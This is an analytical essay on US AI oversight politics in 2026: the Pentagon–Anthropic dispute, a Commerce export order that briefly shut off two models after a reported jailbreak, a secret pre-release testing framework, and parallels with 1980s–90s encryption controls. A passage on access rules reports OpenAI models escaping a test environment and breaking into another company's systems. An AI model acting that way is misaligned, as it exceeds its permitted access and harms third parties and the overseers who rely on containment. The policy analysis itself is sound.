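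The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos is good evidence that an office's mission can matter more than its department's position. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had just called Anthropic a national security risk, but Mythos was useful for the NSA's work on software flaws. Lin's injunction had removed some obstacles, though the designation under the 2018 law still applied to the Pentagon.

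Trump also softened his position. After the G7 summit in June, he said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense research institute RUSI. The Pentagon still kept defending its designation in court, and in September Hegseth celebrated the appeal ruling: "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This fits bureaucratic politics theory, which predicts that a department will continue a fight after the president has lost interest in it. However, Trump could have ordered Hegseth to withdraw the designation, and there is no sign that he did.

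### Eighteen days offline

By June, Anthropic had two new models. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations, and Fable 5 was a public version with added safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) and the law firm HSF Kramer describe most of what followed.

- **June 9:** Anthropic released Fable 5, having given the government a preview.
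- **June 11 and 12:** Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.
- **June 12:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no means of separating American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.
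- **June 15:** Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials.
- **June 23:** Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.
- **June 26:** Commerce allowed a limited group of vetted users to return to Mythos 5.
- **June 30:** Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the current basis for dual-use licensing. BIS, Commerce's licensing office, can impose a new requirement on one company by writing to it, without changing the general rules. Officials had used this power to restrict sales of advanced chips, but never foreigners' access to a frontier model.

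Export control law was a doubtful basis for the directive. Under the rules on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, while the model stays on a server. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that makes this point about models on American servers. By contrast, someone who downloaded encryption code in the 1990s received the code itself. Legion argued that the directive exceeded every legal power the government could claim. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and regained permission in less than three weeks.

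The government worried that someone could use the jailbreak to make Fable 5 find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to Gold's CNN report, *'It feels like early COVID'*, the company also considered the government's response exaggerated and technically unfounded. Rasser could not establish whether anyone had independently confirmed Amazon's finding.

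A jailbreak alone did not justify a shutdown. The UK's AI Security Institute had found several vulnerabilities in the same models, and Anthropic had published them in its own safety documentation. The case for a shutdown depended on how much harm this particular flaw made possible, but the White House and Anthropic began working on a way to rate the severity of such flaws only after the order had taken effect. Acting before the tests were complete could still have been sensible if the possible harm was very large, but the shutdown also did harm by taking the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

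### Who made the decision

CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Even so, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with Amazon's. Fall's meetings with Anthropic probably helped officials decide how to restore access, but they took place after the decision to cut it off.

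Transformer describes the order as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the order, seems to have had less influence. Politico named seven officials in the early discussions. Four worked in the White House, among them Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The others were Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS. The list included nobody from CAISI, the NSA or the rest of the Pentagon.

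If these reports are right, a few individuals mattered more than their agencies' normal procedures. That would be harder to explain by the agencies' missions than by Allison's bargaining model, whose actors are individual officials. The reports also differ from Krasner's account, because they mostly describe people who could influence the president and include little about what Trump himself decided.

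Bessent's conduct is particularly hard to explain by his office. In March his department stopped using Anthropic's products on Trump's orders. In June he received Amazon's warning, and later he and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A treasury secretary might reasonably fear attacks on banks and also want banks to have the best defensive tools, so the Treasury's mission is compatible with both of his positions in June and gives no basis for predicting either.

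Industry pressure explains how the episode started better than it explains the result, because companies did not share a single position that officials could have followed. Amazon's warning persuaded officials to act against another company's product, and Rasser objects that they let one company's untested claim determine what happened to another. But companies also wanted access restored. Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, favoured more industry-friendly terms, in line with Sacks's views.

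### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of approved organizations while officials examined security concerns. OpenAI limited the release but objected to the government continuing to handle new models this way. It later made the model generally available. According to HSF Kramer, the discussions reportedly involved officials responsible for cybersecurity and technology policy. Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved in the delay and the later approval.

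This was a request, and the June executive order had made government review voluntary. But Anthropic's models were still largely unavailable, so OpenAI had reason to worry about what might happen if it refused.

The request to OpenAI also bears on whether the order against Anthropic was retaliation. Rasser thought an outside observer could reasonably suspect personal hostility, given Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, although the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration's allies denied a connection. OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February, just as Anthropic lost its own, and still faced restrictions in June, so hostility to Anthropic cannot explain both interventions. It might explain why Anthropic got an order with a 90-minute deadline while OpenAI got a request, but the report of a specific jailbreak in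 a model that was already public might also explain the difference.

### What each department treated as the danger

The Pentagon feared having too little control over a tool it wanted to use. In the worked example from the first section, this corresponds to a high value for *D*, the damage from a needless restriction, because a model that refuses a lawful order could endanger troops. The Commerce Department's order reflected more concern about *H*, the harm from a capability reaching the wrong people. Someone with a simple view of the two departments would have expected the opposite, with the military worried about dangerous technology and the trade department about lost sales.

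The Pentagon's leadership explains the timing of the conflict better than its mission does. Its demand fits the mission, since armed forces generally want to decide for themselves how to use their equipment, but the mission was the same in 2024 and 2025, when Pentagon officials accepted Anthropic's restrictions. The policy changed in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use. Trump's decision to extend the ban to every agency explains the conflict's scale.

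Commerce's order was stricter in scope because it stopped everyone from using two models, whereas the Pentagon's label mainly affected military work once Lin had blocked the wider measures. The label lasted far longer, though. The order is strong evidence against expecting civilian departments to be more lenient, but weaker evidence against predictions based on a particular office's mission. BIS exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and its officials know how to use export restrictions.

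Even this narrower version of the theory explains only part of what happened. BIS does not appear to have discovered the danger, and no published account shows its staff asking for the order. The people around Trump needed legal authority for an order that could take effect the same afternoon, and Commerce had it. The Treasury, which received the warning, would have had to find another way to act. Commerce's legal powers therefore explain its role better than any general preference for strictness does. CAISI, also part of Commerce, had tested the model, but it had no power to restrict it and little influence over the officials who had that power.

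## The testing programme under Executive Order 14409, June to December 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's report. CAISI's staff could keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gold later described a wider restriction that barred CAISI from communicating with the public or attending interagency meetings.

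### A partial halt to publication

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". This did not explain why publication had to stop. One plausible reason is that the order made the new hacking benchmark classified, and public reports on the same abilities might have revealed something about it. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group of agencies work that CAISI was already doing.

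Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on June 26. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's public tests had exposed security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. An early version of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), said he had led a bipartisan coalition of senators, but the letter carries only his signature, and his office later edited the release.

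CAISI still published some assessments. On July 17 CAISI (2026) released one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Six days later, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a newer Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a public test of 41 software flaws, the leading models gained the ability to run any code they chose on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

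The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public therefore learned a good deal from the study about how well those models could hack. This suggests that a government can publish useful results while keeping other tests secret.

In August, Khanna complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study these subjects and publish results where appropriate. CAISI continued to write guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

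### CAISI's directors, staff and budget

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director on July 20, three months after taking the job, Axios reported. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), and promised to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June, became CAISI's acting director while continuing to run NIST. CAISI still had no permanent head in early November. Khanna asked in his letter why the White House had "ousted" Fall, but he also wrote that Fall resigned, and he offered no evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

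CAISI was also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Gold reported "less than $15 million in annual funding" and roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as the British institute had. The two budget figures are compatible because the first is the centre's allocation and the second is a ceiling on all its funding. The larger figure may include money from elsewhere in the government, though neither report says so.

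These figures work out to about $330,000 a year per staff member at CAISI and nearly $900,000 at the British institute. The comparison is rough, since the numbers come from different reports, but the difference matters because testing frontier models requires expensive computing as well as staff.

### How the framework reportedly works

The order had given agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for testing models before release. On August 3 the White House said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials briefed these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia, and told them that the government would not publish the framework.

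What outsiders know about the framework therefore comes mostly from people who attended the briefing or heard about it afterwards. Combined with the text of the order, their accounts suggest the following procedure:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA director decides, using the classified benchmark.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can choose to submit it for up to 30 days before giving it to outside partners. Officials want a version as close to the finished product as possible.
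4. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits employees' access to it and logs who uses it.
5. Officials from several agencies review the model.
6. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.
7. The developer releases the model more widely. The order does not require it to obtain permission.

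The process normally starts with the developer, but it does not have to. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that the order does not require the NSA director to wait for a company's request before deciding that a model is covered. The White House also approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed.

The accounts leave some key terms unclear. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Under the order, whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability, so the broader reference to national security could extend the programme to biological weapons and other dangers. Excluding open models narrows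 the programme, because the order's definition is based on a model's capabilities, regardless of whether the public can download it.

A review before release would arguably be most valuable for open models, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. But several of the leading open models come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer. Mitchell reported that officials told companies the programme might add open models later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. The timing suggests he may have influenced the exemption, but no account shows that he asked for it.

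The rule on employees is also ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean that a company's own staff might have limited access to the model during the review. Such a limit could be a useful precaution, since in July OpenAI models, reportedly including an unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But it would come late if companies submit nearly finished models, because their staff will already have used them for weeks or months.

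Being chosen as a trusted partner could be worth a great deal of money, because partners can repair their systems or start building products before their competitors. Axios could not establish who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) again listed foreign governments' access among the unresolved issues.

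### The NSA's request for "all the models"

Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that the agency was talking to leading developers, but Kosiba did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. His remarks did not show that testing under the framework had begun.

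"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, as other customers do, runs a copy on government computers, or receives a model to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires judging whether the model is too dangerous to release. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, had directed agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, so Kosiba may have been speaking mainly as a customer.

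According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it in June.

The NSA therefore has both a duty to warn others about a model that is good at hacking and an interest in using the same ability for spying. Early access serves both purposes, so Kosiba's request is easy to predict from the agency's mission. It is harder to predict from that mission where the director will set the threshold. A low threshold would bring in more models for early inspection, but it might also discourage companies from volunteering or draw attention to abilities that the agency would like to use quietly. The director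 has to weigh these considerations in secret, much as the NSA once did when advising NIST on encryption.

### Whether the programme amounts to licensing

The order disclaims mandatory licensing and does not make it an offence to release a model without permission. Critics from different political camps nevertheless call the programme licensing in practice. They include the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

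The case that companies needed approval in practice rests largely on the June export order against Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6 that followed it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wider release, which came the next day. A company watching these events might reasonably conclude that it needed approval, whatever Executive Order 14409 said.

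The think tank goes too far in saying that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 before releasing it, so the company did not get into trouble for refusing a review. The episode showed that officials could use another law to stop a model after its release. This gives companies a strong reason to settle any objections before release, but the government may still act against companies that cooperate.

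Government purchasing could add to the pressure. Tillipman argues that agencies can turn a voluntary review into a condition of doing business without issuing any rule that mentions licensing. An agency might at first favour suppliers whose models had been through the review, and later refuse to consider any others. Large contractors could then demand the same of the companies whose models they build into their products, including companies with no federal contracts.

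FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud computing, is a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and eventually became law. Tillipman wrote before the framework was complete, so her argument is a forecast. It is plausible because few purchasing officials could judge a model's hacking ability themselves, and most would be glad to rely on someone else's review.

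The description fits large companies with closed models and federal contracts much better than it fits other developers. Semafor reported that smaller companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the programme. Developers of open models face no review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they accepted that officials might have had real security concerns in June, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They asked which agencies evaluated models and made decisions, what standards and legal powers they used, and whether a company would get notice and be able to offer technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how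 officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. The letter went to six officials in the White House and the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments, but not to the NSA director, who had the clearest formal authority under the order.

### The administration's reply

White House officials said that the programme was voluntary and that they were consulting many more companies than the three largest developers. Gold reported that they also defended dividing the work among several departments, on the grounds that AI affects so many industries. Some people in Washington added that detailed rules might soon be out of date. One White House official told Axios that the fact that materials are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the likelihood that the framework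 would change.

These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, and an attacker might learn from them. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist who generally favours light regulation, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Publishing the deadlines, the officials responsible and the route for appeals would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Officials could also publish a framework that is still changing if they gave it a date and a version number, as NIST does with its draft guides.

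Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a public-records request for the framework. Officials had told companies that they planned a public event to promote it, which seems inconsistent with the claim that its contents were too sensitive to release.

### CAISI moves toward the White House

CAISI's place in the government was also changing. Gold reported in late August that some officials wanted the NSA to do the testing, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. People had also suggested moving CAISI to another department or into the White House.

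In October the White House partly adopted the last idea. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

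Each account makes its own side look good. In one, the White House appears to be fixing a problem at Commerce, and in the other, Lutnick appears to have offered what others later took. If he did make the offer, it dates from about April, around the time of the dispute over who should direct CAISI and shortly before Commerce officials opposed a testing centre under the intelligence agencies. An agency head protecting his authority would not normally invite rivals to share it. Lutnick may have hoped that sharing control would keep CAISI from leaving Commerce altogether, or he may have wanted help from officials closer to the president.

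On October 4, Trump announced a new group to deal with AI after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. The job gave an intelligence chief responsibility for broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

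In May the White House cyber office had proposed a large evaluation centre within Clayton's office. The October arrangement made him responsible for coordinating policy, but the reports do not mention a testing centre for him, and the three CAISI officials were to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce kept CAISI as a formal part of NIST, and the NSA kept the power to decide which models are covered. Nobody is known to have proposed this combination at the start, which is what the theory of bureaucratic politics would predict. The president's choice still mattered, since only Trump could have given Clayton the new role.

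In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials but did not name the office or say whether this was the October plan or a further step. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, still describes it as industry's main contact in the government.

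Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress inconvenient findings, perhaps to please AI companies. The danger is real, but CAISI's position in the Commerce Department had offered little protection. White House officials had already stopped its reports and had reportedly overruled the choice of its director. But an informal arrangement leaves few documents for Congress or a court to examine, so if a finding changed before it reached the president, outsiders might never learn who had changed it.

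Supporters of the move expect closeness to the president to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The events of June give some reason to expect more influence. People around Trump decided then to restrict Anthropic's models, and CAISI's tests apparently had little effect on their decision. Officials working closer to the president would be harder to overlook, but they would also find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the White House. In September Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would check it.

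It is less certain that CAISI will get more money. The president can ask for a larger budget, but Congress would have to approve it. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

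## What the cases share and where they differ

The table scores seven disputes against the four predictions of bureaucratic politics theory. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Dispute | Positions follow missions | Control of thresholds, access or secrecy shapes the result | A bargain nobody proposed | Losers appeal outside |
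|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian computer security, 1984–91 | Partly. The NSA sought control, but Commerce opposed an early bill to strengthen its own standards bureau. | Yes. The NSA lost formal authority in 1988 but still designed the signature standard. | Yes. The 1987 Act gave Commerce the final say but was milder towards Defense than an earlier House version. | Partly. The NSA hoped for a friendlier committee, but the Bureau of Standards barely fought. |
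| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Partly. The FBI and the NSA asked for what their work required, but NIST defended a secret cipher. | Partly. The NSA controlled the design and the secrecy, but few people bought the chip. | Partly. The White House took the NSA's design without the compulsion that security officials thought necessary. | Partly. Opponents went to Congress, but they were companies and privacy groups, not a defeated agency. |
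| Encryption exports, 1992–2000 | Partly. The NSA resisted strong exports, but Commerce rejected a bill that would have given it sole authority. | Yes. Licensing moved to Commerce with the security agencies' conditions attached, and exporters gained little at first. | Yes. The final rules freed most exports but kept a review that the SAFE bill would have removed. | Yes. The FBI's director asked a Senate subcommittee for controls that the administration had not proposed. |
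| Satellite exports, 1996–2014 | Partly. Defense obtained a stronger say in licensing, but it also supported the transfer to Commerce. | Unclear. Exports became harder under State, but the law and the political climate changed too. | Partly. Three departments negotiated the 1996 transfer, but Congress imposed the 1998 reversal. | Unclear. The reversal followed investigations into help for China's rockets, with no evident appeal by a losing department. |
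| Public encryption standards, from 2000 | Partly. The NSA promoted a generator that could serve interception, but NIST did not act on users' behalf. | Yes. The NSA would not explain its numbers, and NIST adopted them anyway. | No. The generator entered the standard much as the NSA had designed it. | No. Outside researchers, not NIST, made the risk widely known. |
| AI testing, 2023–26 | Partly. The NSA asked for access to every model, but the Treasury pressed for action harder than most. | Probably. The NSA director decides which models are covered, but the decisions are secret. | Yes. The NSA, CAISI and several White House offices ended up sharing the work in a way nobody is known to have proposed. | Partly. Officials spoke to the press anonymously, but Commerce did not protest in public. |
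| Restrictions on Anthropic, 2026 | No. The Pentagon objected to a model's limits, while Commerce restricted two models because their limits might fail. | No. CAISI had tested one of the models, but its findings apparently had little influence. | No. The Pentagon carried out the threat it had made at the start. | Partly. Anthropic went to court, but no agency that valued its models protested openly. |

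### Where the predictions fail

The prediction about missions never holds completely, and the exception is usually a civilian agency. The NSA and the FBI mostly behaved as predicted. However, Commerce turned down additional authority in 1985 and 1997, NIST accepted limits on its independence in 1989, and Commerce said nothing when the June 2026 order left out CAISI. Wilson's observation that agencies avoid work that earns them powerful enemies could explain these exceptions, but if both seeking power and refusing it confirm the theory, neither is good evidence for it.

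A better explanation may be that Commerce has no single mission. It promotes trade, licenses exports and writes standards, so its secretary can cite one of these tasks to justify almost any position. The theory works best for agencies with one dominant task and explains less about the departments that usually represent the civilian side.

There was little bargaining in the dispute over encryption standards because NIST had no expert on elliptic curves and so no firm position of its own to defend. Bendor and Hammond had anticipated this, noting that officials who control information can get their way without asking.

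The restrictions on Anthropic fit the theory worst. A few people around Trump decided on the June export order within a day or so, too fast for agencies' usual procedures to matter much. The theory better explains what happened afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in mid-July the Air Force told many large military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by September 1. Trump had said the month before that the company was no longer a threat.

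The prediction about thresholds, access and secrecy fits the cases best. It clearly holds in three disputes, probably holds in a fourth, and clearly fails only in the one that moved fastest.

### Presidents, companies and experts

Presidential choice does not seem decisive, because much of the policy on Clipper and on AI testing survived a change of president and party. Clinton adopted Clipper, building on the Bush administration's preparations, and Trump left Biden's division of AI testing in place for more than 16 months. The sharpest changes, in 1987, 1996, 1999 and 2026, each came during a presidency. The president and the agencies' missions stayed the same when Mythos was released, but Chris McGuire, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter, that the release had caused a "sea change" in the Trump administration's AI policy.

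Krasner's theory also allows for presidents who change their minds, but applying it then requires evidence of what the president thought. That evidence exists for some decisions. Trump publicly ordered every agency to stop using Claude, and only he could have put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy. For most of 2026, there is better evidence of the influence of people close to him than of his own views. Horizon notes that Vice President Vance joined Bessent in questioning technology executives about model security in April, although neither of the June documents gave Vance's office a formal task. The Inquirer described the result as policy driven by "whim and influence", which fits the June shutdown but not the executive order, whose main provisions survived a cancelled signing ceremony and two weeks of lobbying.

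Industry pressure explains the retreat from Clipper in 1994 and the export rules of 2000 better than the agencies' missions do. It also explains why the government's preview of new models shrank from 90 days to 30. But companies had opposed the encryption controls for most of a decade before they won, and satellite makers lost in 1998 even though they wanted easier exports. Companies seem to have succeeded when they could point to foreign competitors and had enough votes in Congress to threaten the administration. Their pressure explains little about Dual_EC_DRBG, which few customers had reason to want.

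Of the rival explanations, expertise is the hardest to separate from an agency's mission. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to attack-test the leading models. This is overstated, since CAISI also tests leading models' hacking ability. Still, the NSA's skills are a sufficient reason for letting its director decide which models are covered.

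Expertise explains the rest of the June order less well. The order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. As CSIS pointed out, the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise were only consulted, and Bessent's personal involvement probably influenced the choice.

An agency's expertise also depends on earlier political decisions. NIST had few cryptographers partly because Congress and successive administrations had not paid for more, and CAISI is small for a similar reason. When an official defers to the NSA today because it knows more, past budget decisions may have created that gap in expertise.

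When both sides see the same secrets, or when officials change jobs, it can be easier to tell whether a disagreement comes from the agencies' expertise or from their missions. In the 1990s, the National Research Council's committee and Representative Patrick Kennedy drew opposite conclusions about export controls after classified briefings. This suggests that they weighed the risks of controlling too much and too little differently, although they may not have heard the same briefing.

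Three senior CAISI officials were due to move to the White House in October 2026, which may soon provide better evidence. If they became less willing to publish test results soon after moving, their new position would be a likelier cause than new technical knowledge. A larger budget for CAISI would provide another test. If CAISI came to match the NSA's skills in cyber testing and the NSA director still controlled the threshold, expertise alone would no longer explain that control.

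### The directive of 1984 and the order of 2026

Reagan, in his 1984 directive, and Trump, in his 2026 order, both acted without Congress and gave the NSA director the main technical judgement. In 1984 that judgement concerned security standards for government computers, and in 2026 it concerns which AI models the order covers. The Commerce Department had no seat in the steering group that oversaw the 1984 policy. Under the 2026 order, officials must consult Commerce about the benchmark, but the NSA director need not consult it before deciding the threshold.

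Both documents also relied on a category that officials could widen. In 1986 the White House expanded "sensitive" information to include economic and agricultural data, and database companies could read the new definition and object. But if the NSA director lowered the threshold for covered models, most companies would be unable to tell, because the threshold is classified.

The NSA's formal power is narrower this time. The 1984 directive let it approve or reject security standards for the whole government, whereas under the order a developer can decline to submit a model. The order's text in the Federal Register also makes CISA responsible for protecting civilian federal systems, and the NSA has only an advisory role in the Treasury's clearinghouse. But the order reaches further into private business because it concerns products that companies have not yet released.

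Congress took more than three years to overturn the 1984 arrangement, and did so after banks and database firms had joined the complaints. A similar coalition would be harder to assemble now because the largest AI companies commented on the testing framework before it was final. The developers with the clearest grievance are the smaller ones that officials did not brief.

### How far the comparison with encryption holds

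In 2026, several people compared the two periods. Neil Chilson, the AI policy specialist who criticized the secrecy of the testing framework, argued in May that Commerce should oversee AI testing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Chilson argued that security officials had opposed strong encryption and pressed for back doors, would have crippled the internet if they had succeeded, and would do the same to AI. Chilson thought putting them in charge would be even worse than an "FDA for AI".

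Chilson is right that the NSA long resisted strong encryption, but the civilian agency he prefers offered little protection against that resistance. NIST issued the Clipper standard over nearly unanimous objections from industry and the public, and later published the NSA's suspect random-number generator. Commerce's formal authority did not help much when its staff depended on the NSA's knowledge. That is a reason to pay for independent expertise at CAISI, whichever agency has authority.

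EFF compared the June export order with the old controls on encryption software, which it had fought in court by arguing that "code is speech". The comparison is stronger for open models than for Fable 5, which nobody could download. EFF acknowledged that AI models raise new questions. The Ninth Circuit also withdrew its best-known opinion on whether code is speech before that case ended.

The National Law Review drew a different parallel, between Clipper and the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on Claude. It argued that changing a product's safety design for one powerful customer makes everyone less safe. This was true of Clipper, because every chip contained the same means of access, but it is less clearly true of Claude. The Pentagon could use a version without the limits while everyone else kept the ordinary one, so the main danger would come from what the military did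 with its version.

As in the encryption dispute, the NSA has rare expertise, a small civilian body has to work alongside it, officials keep the criteria secret, and companies worry about losing foreign customers. The main difference is the technology. By the 1990s, a competent programmer anywhere could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but only a few companies hold the strongest AI models, and building one takes enormous computing power. Commerce's order cut off everyone's access to two models within hours, and no government could have done the same with encryption.

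The possible harm also differs, and this is where the comparison is most likely to mislead. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. When the controls ended, police and spies lost access to some messages, but users everywhere gained security, and Blaze's figures suggest that wiretaps kept working. A model that is good at hacking, however, can harm people who have never used it. The failure of encryption controls shows only that controls fail when the technology is easy to copy, not that controls on such models would be needless. The need for them depends largely on whether defenders can use these models to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

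Open models bring back part of the old problem, because controls on closed models cannot do much once a comparable model is public. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), researchers have reproduced Mythos's style of reasoning about software flaws with models that anyone can download. In CAISI's July tests, however, the leading open model was still far behind the best American ones at carrying out attacks. If that gap persists, controls on closed models can allow time for repairs. But the testing framework leaves out open models altogether.

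### The encryption dispute of December 2026

AI and encryption became a single issue in December 2026, when the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to methods that can withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reported that the companies had been discussing their progress privately with the NSA and CAISI since the summer.

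Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their research on breaking encryption at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources cited in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post. The agency was considering security clearances for people who do this work, limits on what customers could ask models to do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be mandatory or which agency would enforce them.

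These plans complicate the usual contrast between an NSA that once wanted weaker products and an NSA that now wants to test powerful ones. Rules on who may look for weaknesses would restore some of the control it had in the 1990s. But the agency also advises users to move quickly to stronger encryption, which it would have little reason to do if it cared only about interception. It seems to be trying both to protect communications and to intercept them, since seeing new findings first would help it warn users and read foreign messages before the senders upgrade.

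NIST was again the quieter agency. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) observed that NIST is responsible for the civilian standards but issued only one short statement, which named no algorithms. He found that the NSA provided the most useful technical information. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

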